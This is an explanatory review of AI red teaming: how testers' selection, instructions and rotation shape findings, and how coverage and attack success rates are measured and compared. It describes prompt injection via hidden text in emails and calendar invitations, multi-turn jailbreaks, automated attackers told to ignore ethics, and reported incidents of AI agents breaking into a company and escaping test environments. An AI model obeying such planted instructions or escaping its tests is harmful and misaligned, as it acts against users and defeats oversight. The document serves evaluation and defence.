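# How the choice, instruction and rotation of red-team testers affect what AI security evaluations find

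## What a red team does and where its assignments come from

A red team is a group of people, AI models or both that tries to make a system fail in order to report how it fails. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began to use independent evaluators to play the attacker against classified computer systems. AI developers took up the practice much later. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

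Red teamers look at how an AI system behaves, guess where it might break, and test those guesses. A benchmark, the other common way to test an AI model, puts the same fixed questions to every system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, counts red teamers' freedom to adapt as a key advantage of the method. This freedom also makes the results depend on who does the testing. According to the same review, the team's composition, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all significantly change the outcome, including which risks the exercise covers. A red team's failure to find problems therefore does not show that the risk is low.

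Red teams look for two broad kinds of failure, security failures and harmful outputs. In a security failure, someone gets the system to act against its owner or user. It might leak private data, use a tool without permission, or abandon its task for one the attacker has set. Such hijacking is a particular worry with agents, AI systems that act through tools such as email or a browser. A harmful output is something the system writes, speaks or draws, such as hate speech, encouragement to self-harm or a biased verdict on a job applicant, and it may occur without an attacker. The two kinds overlap in the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety restrictions. Testers check them differently, because they can usually tell from records whether a file left the system, but people disagree about whether an answer was harmful.

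### One exercise, from scope to report

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that reads a customer's email, answers questions about it and sends replies. Before testing begins, the company draws up a threat model, which describes who might attack, with what access, and to what end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes kinds of access by whether the attacker can only type messages to the agent, or can also plant text in what its tools return or write to its memory. If the company's threat model covers only typed messages, testers have no reason to send the assistant an email with hidden instructions, and the exercise will miss an obvious route of attack.

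At OpenAI, internal teams generally make these first choices because they know the early test results and the details of development. Ahmad and colleagues say the teams consider where they expect new capabilities, where earlier models broke content policy, and how people will use the product. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it skews the list of harms towards problems the developer already knows about or expects. Outside testers can add to the list later.

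The list then determines whom to recruit. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it wanted people with experience of misleading images and of bias in how pictures represent groups. The company also says that a group may need to vary in education, gender, age, location and languages spoken. A team that fits the list closely will probably be good at finding the harms on it and poor at noticing others, so if a harm is left out at the scoping stage, the team may also lack people who would notice it.

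Next the company decides which version of the system the testers get. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model can do and lets testers explore freely, but some of their findings will be obsolete by release. Testing a finished version shows whether the safeguards work. For the email assistant, a test of the language model alone could not show whether the surrounding software stops a message from being sent.

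Written instructions usually describe the system and its safeguards, name the priority risks and explain how to record findings. OpenAI gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to learn about new risks, and assigns fixed domains and threat models when it wants structured results. Ahmad and colleagues note that the interface also affects testing, because a chat window like ChatGPT's encourages exploration while a data-labelling interface directs testers to specific tasks.

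Once the attacks begin, the length and form of testers' attempts skew what they find. Many testers send one message and look at one reply. A model that refuses a request for bomb-making instructions in a single message may comply when the tester hides the purpose and spreads the request over a conversation. An exercise planned around single messages will not find that failure, however good its testers are.

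Someone or something has to decide which attempts worked. This is the judge, which may be a person, a word-matching script or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write it as a function $J$ that takes a prompt $P$ and the system's response $R$ and returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. In its simplest form, over $n$ attempts, the attack success rate is

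$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i),$$

the share of attempts that the judge counted as successes. What the company wants to know is whether the responses really were violations, and $J$ is only a stand-in for that, often a poor one. The difficulty is easy to see in the interviews that Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, held with people who build or reuse sets of attack prompts. One could not settle whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, since the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used test set, because he disagreed with their labels. A third pointed out that a model may answer a question about bombs with instructions that would never work, and a judge must decide whether that counts.

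The rate also depends on how many times a tester tries. If each try has a 5% chance of working and the tries are independent, a tester succeeds on 5% of goals with one try each, but on about 64% ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) with twenty. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be meaningfully compared only if both estimate comparable quantities and the judging measures them validly. A high rate may come from a weak system, an easy assignment or a lenient judge.

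Successful attacks that expose the same failure also need to be merged. If sixty prompts all make the email assistant forward the same password-reset link, most reasonable rules would count them as one failure. The rule needs to be stated because a stricter or looser one would change the total. In the interviews, a practitioner who used BeaverTails, a public set of harmful questions, found more than 100 labelled harmful actions in it, most of them rewordings of the same few. Without a rule for merging, nobody can calculate coverage, which is the share of a stated set of possible failures that the team has found or properly tested for.

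Finally, the company sorts the findings against its policies. Some findings break an existing rule. When no rule covers a finding, the company must write one, change the model's behaviour or drop the matter. While testing the speech features of GPT-4o, OpenAI's red teamers found that the model sometimes replied in an unintended imitation of the user's voice, and OpenAI then built a safeguard and a test for it. Findings often become automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used red teamers' prompts as seeds from which GPT-4 generated many more. This saves a lot of work, but the generated prompts repeat the bias in what the testers chose to explore, since a harm that no tester explored supplies no seeds.

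### Who does the testing

In-house specialists can start early and work on systems that the company may not show to outsiders. Their knowledge tends to be technical. Majumdar and colleagues, citing earlier research, report that most employee testers have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. Microsoft concedes in a July 2026 post, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, that no single internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and subject expertise that the riskiest failures require. The post announces gifts to 18 university laboratories and a network of outside specialists, so Microsoft had a programme to promote, but the admission is against its own interest.

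Outside experts fill some of those gaps. Scientists, for instance, helped OpenAI test how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biology experiments. Companies and researchers can more easily recruit large numbers of crowd workers, whom they pay by the task through online platforms. Members of the public take part in contests and bounty schemes, which can grow very large. One practitioner in the interview study helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) catalogues manual exercises with anywhere from fewer than 100 testers to 1,000 or more, some working alone and others in teams.

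The remaining testers are AI models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), automated red teaming typically has three parts: a model that writes attacks, the target, and a model that judges the result. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a version in which a language model first generates goals, such as getting ChatGPT to explain how to steal a car. Developers then train a second model to reach each goal, rewarding it for success and for attacks that differ from its earlier ones. OpenAI added the second reward because automated attackers had tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that did not work. The goals and rewards serve as the attacking model's assignment.

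The pool of human testers can be narrow. All 22 practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had a computer science background. Fifteen were PhD students and three worked in industry. Twenty treated red teaming as a search through the enormous space of possible prompts, judged by how much of it they covered and how efficiently. The other two, trained in language processing, treated it as detecting inappropriate content. Nineteen tested only single-turn exchanges. Several thought that other disciplines could help, and one said that judging an answer about poison gas takes a professional, but none had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. Those who reused existing prompt sets mostly adopted the definitions of harm that came with them.

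The sample makes the field look narrower than it is. The interviewers searched sites where computer scientists share data and code for people who had made or reused published prompt sets, and 22 of the 76 they invited agreed to talk. They also left out projects on security exploits, so the study applies much more to harmful outputs than to hijacked agents or leaked data. Still, other researchers and companies reuse these prompt sets, so a small group's assumptions can spread widely.

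### Three sources of assignment bias

Assignment bias is a red team's systematic tendency to find some failures and miss others because of what its testers are assigned and who gets each assignment, rather than because of the system under test. It has three sources, and each calls for a different remedy.

A red team's findings depend partly on who the testers are, what they are told and what they have already tried. A tester who reads only English cannot tell whether an email assistant turns abusive in Korean, and a security engineer may see at once that a calendar invitation can carry hidden commands. If the same engineer is told to look for offensive replies, they may never open the calendar. After a week of successful attacks through hidden text, a tester is likely to keep trying hidden text, and a tester who spent the week failing to produce a particular harm may come to think the system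 is safe from it. A company can recruit different testers or rewrite their instructions. Rotation, which moves testers to a different harm, target or role between rounds, mainly addresses the influence of their earlier work.

Observers of real exercises can rarely tell these sources apart. OpenAI chooses cybersecurity experts because cybersecurity is a priority, and may then instruct them to focus on it. If they report cybersecurity failures, their expertise and their instructions explain the result equally well. Separating the two requires a study that varies one and holds the other fixed.

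### The outside evaluators of late 2026

By autumn 2026, the question of who tests AI systems had become public. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had got out of test environments and into outside organisations' systems. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator. California passed two laws that month, one on standards for verification organisations and one on a registry of evaluators, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports.

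In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the head of a nonprofit that lobbies for independent verification estimates that the sector expected to do this work has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the laboratories rely on a handful of small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Red teaming is only part of evaluators' work; some measure capabilities and others review a company's safety procedures. But if the same few groups test every large developer's models, a kind of failure they tend to overlook may go unnoticed at all of those developers.

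Some outside evaluators have gained wider access, but much of the assignment still comes from the company under test. Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access close to an employee's, with the right to publish their own assessments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. The developers have considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

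Assignments also set how much time testers have, and outsiders often get little. A policy head at one evaluation group told NPR that they commonly have 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for the Astra model but received four. According to a voluntary standard for such work, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment.

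## What coverage means and what it is a share of

SecureBio reduced the scope of its Astra assessment because it had too few days. How much that cost depends on what a complete assessment would have included. Coverage expresses this as a fraction:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|F \cap U|}{|U|}$$

Here $U$ is a stated set of possible failures, $F$ is the set of failures that the red team found or properly tested for, and the bars denote the number of members in a set. A coverage figure means little without its $U$, since a team can raise its score by making $U$ smaller.

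The numerator is also a problem, because many scores count an item only when an attack succeeds. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tested agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other content that the agent reads. Its automated attacker uses a catalogue of 132 ways to construct these instructions, grouped into 34 techniques and six classes. It tried all 132 against Claude Haiku 5.5 and succeeded with 10, or 8%. A low score of this kind may therefore mean either that the attacker tried few methods or that the system resisted most of them. Counting the methods tried can also overstate what was tested, because the attacking model sometimes wrote a different kind of instruction from the one its prompt specified.

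He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, describe a Google tool that maps an agent and separates confirmed vulnerabilities from partial, failed and untested ones. They do not treat a failed attempt as proof that the agent is secure.

### Four denominators

Coverage is most often measured as a share of a list of harms. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes coverage as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", but in practice testers work from categories that somebody has chosen. The paper reports criticisms that in-house teams favour the developer's categories over those that users might name, and that general lists fit particular products badly. In a 2024 exercise for the US standards agency NIST, for example, testers tried to make a film and television assistant reveal spoilers, which is a failure for this product but one that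 few general lists of AI harms would include.

A team can also count kinds of attack. This matters for security because an attacker needs only one that works. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to "turn injection", one way of faking the structure of a conversation. The general attacker had therefore not got the most out of that technique. The size of this denominator depends on how finely the team divides attacks into kinds. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research group FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which combine into more than 100 million variants even though the collection leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's replies.

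What a company would most like to know is its share of the distinct failures that exist in the system. Nobody knows that number.

The last denominator is the range of situations in which people will actually use the system. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) says that any safety claim requires test inputs that represent those in deployment. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot, for which attacks unrelated to banking may produce a misleading success rate. If 60% of an email assistant's customers write in languages other than English, an English-only exercise represents at most 40% of them, however many harms it covers.

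The same exercise can therefore have high coverage by one measure and low coverage by another. Damianakis and Psounis ran a single fixed attack template against the open model Qwen3.6-35B in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel and office tasks. It worked in 98 scenarios. The template combined five techniques from three classes, so it covered half of the classes, 15% of the techniques and 4% of the 132 finer types. He and colleagues report that ASPIRE reached 98.4% of the tools and all of the environments (places such as a mailbox or calendar where an attacker can plant text) in the agents they tested. Those percentages are shares of the places to look for vulnerabilities, and a team could reach them all and still miss most of the vulnerabilities.

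### Ninety successes against nine failures

Suppose two teams each make 100 attempts on the email assistant. Team A succeeds 90 times, always by hiding text that makes the assistant forward a password-reset link. Team B succeeds 12 times but exposes nine distinct failures, including leaking a contact list, deleting a calendar and insulting a correspondent in Korean. Team A's attack success rate is 90% and Team B's is 12%. If the company had listed 20 possible failures beforehand, including all those the teams found, Team A would have covered 5% of the list and Team B 45%.

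If team A disguised its 90 texts as invoices, poems and legal notices, its prompt diversity score would rise, but it would still have found only one failure. Damianakis and Psounis saw something similar when they compared their attacker with PIMiner, which reuses a library of strategies. Their attacker succeeded with 31 techniques and PIMiner with 22, but PIMiner's attack texts were as varied as theirs when measured with one text-comparison model and more varied when measured with another.

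Team A's result is still useful because its attack works nearly every time, and one reliable attack may do more damage than nine that rarely succeed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) criticizes success rates for merging how fully the system complied, how severe the result was, what the attack cost and how much the outcome depended on the settings. It recommends reporting each separately. Coverage also leaves out most of these.

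Success rate and breadth also differ in real tests. According to Damianakis and Psounis, a version of ASPIRE that only exploited known weaknesses succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A version that only explored succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) had AI models attack the same system repeatedly. One model fully succeeded in 85% of its runs. Another fully succeeded in only 56%, but took 98 different paths in 100 runs. Those paths show variety in method but not necessarily in the failures found, since many of them may exploit the same vulnerability.

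Expertise can produce more successful attacks without much widening the range of weaknesses found. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of their building blocks and 500 that experts put together. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the experts found 385 and 231. Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts improved attacks on the same weak points rather than finding different ones. They base this on the two methods' success rates rising and falling together across models and areas (a rank correlation of 0.93), though I would put less weight on that correlation than they do.

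Ten pairs of averages cannot show whether two attacks exploit the same weakness. Experts who choose from a fixed set of parts also have little chance of finding a new kind of attack. Still, the 385 universal jailbreaks certainly represent fewer than 385 separate failures.

### The rule for merging duplicates

The comparison between teams A and B depends on what counts as one failure. Suppose team A used three methods of persuasion in two places, emails and calendar invitations, and team B's findings fall into four harm categories. The counts under four different rules might be:

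| What counts as one failure | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each successful prompt | 90 | 12 |
| Each combination of consequence, method and place | 6 | 10 |
| Each problem that needs its own fix | 1 | 9 |
| Each harm category | 1 | 4 |

Team A wins easily under the first rule and loses under the others. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) comes close to using the first rule. It lists 573 "findings" from 674 attacks on the model Llama Scout and a success rate of 85%, which is 573 divided by 674, so the number of findings adds no information to the rate. He and colleagues use the second rule, which is stricter about repetition but still counts a weakness several times if an attacker can reach it by several methods.

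The third rule comes from software testing, where people have dealt with duplicates for much longer. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), a comparison of ways to test a Java application, counts vulnerabilities separately only if developers could fix each one independently. The researchers counted alerts from two checkboxes on one form as two vulnerabilities unless they knew that both relied on the same server code, so the total depended partly on how well they knew the program.

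Automatic rules for telling findings apart take less work than manual analysis but are cruder. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), which tests how well AI models find software bugs, gives each crash a signature made of the fault type and up to three function names. A model gets no credit for repeating a signature. Confirming that two crashes share an underlying defect would take manual analysis, which the paper describes as impractical for every finding. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey of testing software with large numbers of generated inputs, describes a case where one common signature method split the same crashes into a large number of groups.

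AI red teams have a harder version of this problem. A language model's failure usually doesn't come from a line of code that a developer could fix. Retraining may remove three seemingly separate failures at once, or fix one failure for only half the prompts that exposed it. A team may therefore have to choose its rule for merging failures before anyone knows what the fixes will be, and it should at least publish the rule with the count.

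### A score that counts categories

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, score coverage by the number of threat categories in which a set of attacks triggers a failure:

$$C = \frac{\text{number of categories } j \text{ with } m_j > \tau_j}{k}$$

A detector scores every reply between 0 and 1 in each of the $k$ categories. $m_j$ is the highest score that any reply reached in category $j$, and the category counts as triggered if $m_j$ exceeds the threshold $\tau_j$. $C$ is the share of categories triggered.

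Wei and colleagues use six categories: data exfiltration, inappropriate tool use, reward hacking (satisfying a metric without doing the real task), sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), deceptive alignment (concealing aims, or behaving differently when apparently unobserved) and chain-of-thought manipulation (giving plausible but misleading reasoning).

The score does show when findings are concentrated in a few categories, a serious problem that the raw count can hide. When Wei and colleagues stopped requiring their system to spread its attacks, it still found 44 vulnerabilities, compared with 47 under the requirement, but the 44 fell into only two of the six categories.

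Above that level the score distinguishes poorly between methods, because one finding is enough to cover a category. Attack templates found 18 vulnerabilities, the automated method AdvPrompter found 23, and Wei and colleagues' own system found 47, but all three score six out of six because each found at least one in every category. Three human experts found 12 vulnerabilities in five categories, and one finding in the sixth, misleading reasoning, would have given them six out of six too.

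The score also doesn't measure how much of a category remains unexplored. Finding five failures counts the same whether the category contains five or 500. A category may be empty because the system is robust or because nobody attacked it competently. A false alarm can also fill a category, which is a real possibility with a detector that is 89% accurate. The labels need careful reading too. Wei and colleagues count invented but realistic personal details as data exfiltration, even where they cannot verify that the model memorised any of them, and prompt injection has no category of its own. They also required their system to reach a score of at least 0.8, so its full coverage partly reflects that requirement.

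Counting finer types of attack can reveal differences in coverage that counting broad classes misses. At equal cost, CtH, an attacker trained to succeed often, broke 84.1% of the AgentDojo scenarios, while Damianakis and Psounis' broad search broke 42.9%. In longer runs, both succeeded with all six classes of attack. Of the 132 finer types, CtH succeeded with 38 and the broad search with 78.

Damianakis and Psounis scored their attacker with the same catalogue they had built it around, which favours it. They checked for this by labelling every attacker's texts without regard to the intended technique, and by comparing attackers at equal numbers of successes, since more successes tend to bring more techniques. With 98 successes each, their attacker's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5.

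### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail at least one of their two conditions for a valid comparison. The rates look easier to compare than coverage because every exercise can produce one.

The first requirement, conceptual coherence, is that both rates estimate comparable quantities. For each exercise, evaluators should therefore state what counts as success, the range of harmful goals they sample from, how they combine the results of repeated tries, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's access and resources.

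In one published comparison, one jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. The first sampled 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising, while the second used one response per request. With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try gives at least one success about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 plain requests from another study and sampled 50 replies to each from Llama 2 7B Chat, with its sampling set to be very random. The success rate was 83% without any jailbreak. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had scored 88%, though with a somewhat different judge.

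The second condition is measurement validity, which requires the prompts and the judge to capture what the exercise is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts treated in the same study as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activity. They found that complying was clearly a violation for one prompt, borderline for seven and clearly acceptable for two.

A judge can distort a comparison between two systems even when it is equally accurate on both. For example, two systems might each fail on half of all attacks, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge catches 76% of real failures on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies, the expected success rate is $0.5 \times 0.76 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 46\%$. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second, the expected rate is 60%. The second system looks much less safe only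 because the judge makes different errors on it. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which changing the judge reversed a ranking. A rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%. They recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method.

The same conditions apply to comparisons between testers. If security engineers succeed on 40% of attempts and crowd workers on 15%, the difference shows little about skill unless both groups had the same goals and number of tries. The judge may also score the groups differently. Strings of nonsense characters can produce confused replies that some judges mistake for compliance, so engineers who favour such strings could gain an undeserved lead over people who write ordinary sentences.

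Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that aims only to prove that a failure exists. One reproducible leak of a customer's email is worth reporting whatever the success rate.

### Measuring a share of an unknown whole

Nobody has a complete list of an AI system's failures, so nobody can know what share of all its failures a red team has found. A company that announces 95% coverage without naming the list it measured against is claiming something it cannot know.

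A company can still measure coverage of a list it states. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a simple version, union coverage, which is the share of a fixed set of test prompts that at least one variant of an attack breaks. If two variants each break 40% of the prompts, their union coverage is 40% when they break the same prompts and 80% when they have no prompts in common. A company could calculate the same figure for testers to see how much each additional person contributes.

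Kaur shows what can be concluded, under certain assumptions, when a test finds no failures. If a system produced a harmful reply to 1% of a certain kind of prompt, 299 independent tests would find no failures less than 5% of the time. Such a result is therefore good evidence against a 1% failure rate, provided the prompts resemble real use and the judge catches the failures. It is poor evidence about rare harms. Even after 520 tests with no failures, the odds that a system fails once in 1,000 prompts rather than once in 2,000 are still 77% of what they were before testing.

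Comparing two teams requires even less. If a system has $N$ distinct failures and the teams find $a$ and $b$ of them, the ratio of their coverage is

$$\frac{a/N}{b/N} = \frac{a}{b},$$

and the unknown $N$ cancels. Team B covers nine times as much as team A whether the email assistant has 20 failures or 2,000. This is enough for many questions about choosing testers, as long as both teams face the same version of the system with the same effort, judge and merging rule.

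Pooling the findings shows what each team adds. If A's one failure is not among B's nine, the pool holds ten, of which A found 10% and B 90%. Dropping team A would lose a failure that B missed, one that A's attack triggers nine times in ten. But the pool leaves out any failure that both teams missed, so these percentages overstate each team's share of all the failures that exist. The overstatement is worst when the testers think alike, because they then tend to miss the same failures. Statistical methods can estimate how many failures were missed from the overlap between teams, but similar testers distort those estimates too.

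## How the wording of an assignment changes what is found

Testers may miss the same failures because they think alike or because they all read the same instructions. Psychologists have studied a related phenomenon, the framing effect, in which people respond differently to the same problem when its wording changes. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1981 with mathematically equivalent choices. For example, people tend to judge a treatment differently when told that it saves 200 of 600 patients than when told that 400 of them die. Michael Feffer, Alice Qian and colleagues apply the idea to red teams in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They use the term more loosely than psychologists do, because some of their changes alter the request itself, such as asking testers to look for copyright violations instead of encouragement to self-harm.

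### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

Feffer and colleagues first reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, of which 38 used human attackers and 190 were automated. They began with the works cited in earlier reviews, searched research databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They sorted the differences between the instructions into thirteen dimensions. The last column below shows what they did with each dimension in the experiment that followed.

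| Dimension | Range in practice | In the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specificity | Any bad behaviour, up to one named area such as medicine | Varied |
| Length | One line to several hundred words | Measured |
| Examples | None, up to complete sample attacks | Measured |
| Definitions of harm | None, up to criteria for each of several categories | Measured |
| Expertise | Anyone, up to licensed professionals | Fixed |
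| Target and access | A chat window, up to direct access to working agents | Five targets, same access |
| Rules of conduct | Lists of forbidden actions, or orders to ignore ethics | Came with the original text |
| Role | Attacking only, or separate attacking, judging and reporting roles | Fixed |
| Judging | A yes-or-no flag afterwards, or a score during the attack | Fixed |
| Format of findings | Free-form or a set template | Fixed |
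| Limits | 30 minutes to two weeks, or a maximum number of tries | Fixed |
| Timing | All together, or each at their own pace | Fixed |
| Incentives | Pay, prizes or appeals to AI safety | Not applicable |

Two exercises that test the same system for the same harm may therefore give testers almost entirely different instructions. Some instructions prevent testers from finding whole kinds of failure. Meta, for example, once told crowd workers to keep every message under about 30 words, so they could not find failures that only a long message would trigger.

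Developers usually give an attacking model a role, such as an expert red-teamer, and tell it that no ethical rules apply. Human testers more often get a goal, perhaps some suggested topics, and a list of things not to do. Their instructions are usually longer and more often concern a particular field, such as healthcare.

The review could include only what organisations publish. Some withhold their instructions to prevent misuse, and others mention red teaming without describing the instructions. The table is therefore a better guide to how instructions can differ than to how common each variant is.

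### An experiment with 45 sets of instructions

For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues used five real sets of instructions written for human testers. Anthropic asked crowd workers to make an assistant behave badly and suggested topics. Meta asked for offensive language and defined three kinds. The Korean university KAIST wrote its instructions for people with experience of a particular stereotype, and the security company Gray Swan wrote for professional penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission. The fifth set came from a public competition, involving the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), to break AI agents.

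A language model rewrote each of the five texts for three areas of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of specificity, which gave 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the least specific version named only the area, the middle version named loss of life, and the most specific version added, as an example, instructions for making the poison ricin.

The same small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then wrote 100 attack prompts from each set and refined them by a standard automated method. The researchers sent the prompts to five open-weight models: three from Mistral, GLM-4.7-Flash itself and the much larger GLM-5.2. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

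The overall success rate was 0.183 with the least specific instructions, 0.161 at the middle level and 0.173 with the most specific. Only psychological harm followed this pattern of falling and then rising (0.207, 0.160, 0.227). For autonomy (0.192, 0.189, 0.153) and physical harm (0.146, 0.131, 0.125), the rate fell with each increase in specificity.

The pattern also depended on the target model. On GLM-5.2, the success rate for physical harm fell from 0.139 to 0.051 when the instructions specified loss of life rather than physical harm in general. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggered the model's refusals. On Mistral-Small, however, the rate for physical harm rose from 0.115 with the least specific instructions to 0.157 with the most specific. Specific instructions may raise success rates against weakly guarded models and lower them against well-guarded ones.

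Even this is uncertain, because the instructions in the autonomy area changed topic as they became more specific. The least specific instructions concerned restrictions on people's ability to make their own decisions. The middle level concerned misuse of intellectual property, and the most specific added a request for a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of specificity from the effect of topic.

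The other results concern how the instructions made the request:

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| With examples | 0.217 |
| Without examples | 0.144 |
| With definitions of harm | 0.151 |
| Without definitions of harm | 0.187 |
| Short | 0.180 |
| Medium length | 0.149 |
| Long | 0.192 |

Including examples was associated with about 50% more successes. The difference was large for autonomy (0.253 against 0.129) and small for psychological harm (0.207 against 0.191). Including definitions was associated with fewer successes overall but made almost no difference for physical harm. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal. They also suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows and long ones supply useful context, while medium-length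 ones restrict it without helping enough. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

### How much the instructions mattered

Feffer and colleagues compared the influence of the instructions with that of the target by fitting a statistical model to the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). After allowing for the other factors, they estimated that a typical shift in the area of harm multiplied the odds by 1.24, and a typical shift in the target by 1.31.

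Starting from a success rate of 17%, close to the average in the experiment, multiplying the odds of success by 1.24 raises the rate to about 20%, and multiplying them by 1.31 raises it to about 21%. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the system under test.

This comparison depends heavily on which systems were tested. Adding a proprietary frontier model that resisted far more attacks raised the typical variation between targets from 0.273 to 1.742 on the log-odds scale, or from a factor of 1.31 to about 5.7 in the odds. The choice of target then mattered far more than the area of harm. The original estimates of variation between areas and between targets are also rough, because they rest on only three areas and five targets.

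The four measured properties of the instructions (specificity, length, examples and definitions) explained about 6% of the variation in whether attacks succeeded, so the instructions alone were a poor predictor of whether a given attack would work. Adding the source text, the area of harm and the target brought this to about 10%. The remaining variation, roughly nine-tenths, came from other factors, such as the particular prompt the attacker wrote.

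Instructions can still matter despite this low figure. If two equally large groups of attacks have success rates of 21.7% and 14.4%, knowing an attack's group explains only about 1% of the variation in individual outcomes, because most attacks in both groups fail. But with 1,000 attacks from each group, the first would produce 217 successes and the second 144. A company that gave testers different instructions for two systems could easily mistake that gap for a difference in safety.

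### Do the instructions decide coverage?

Feffer and colleagues conclude more broadly that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". The experiment supports only part of this, mainly because it measured attack success and not distinct failures. Team A's 90 successes all exposed the same failure, so a higher success rate need not mean wider coverage. Nobody merged the successes that exposed the same problem, and the successes varied widely in severity. For example, the judge marked as harmful a reply that filled in a branding form for a new energy drink with Red Bull's name and a description of its logo, and this counted as much as a usable recipe for a poison would have.

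The results for examples and definitions have a further weakness, because Feffer and colleagues did not vary these features independently of the rest of the instructions. Of the five source texts, two came with examples (Anthropic's and the AISI competition's) and two with definitions (Meta's and the competition's). The comparison "with and without examples" is therefore a comparison of two texts with three others, which also differ in tone, purpose and much else. With only five texts, even thousands of attacks cannot separate the effect of examples from the effects of those other differences.

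In a repeat of the experiment with a frontier model as the attacker, neither examples nor definitions had a statistically significant effect in the main test, which adjusted for other differences between the source texts. Both became highly significant when the researchers removed that adjustment. They removed it because five texts are too few to separate the effect of examples from the effect of the text they came in. But removing the adjustment doesn't solve that problem, and the apparent advantage of examples may come from the rest of the text.

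The advice about length is no more reliable, because length was also largely confounded with the source text and had no significant effect when the frontier model was the only target. These results don't justify rewriting a medium-length brief.

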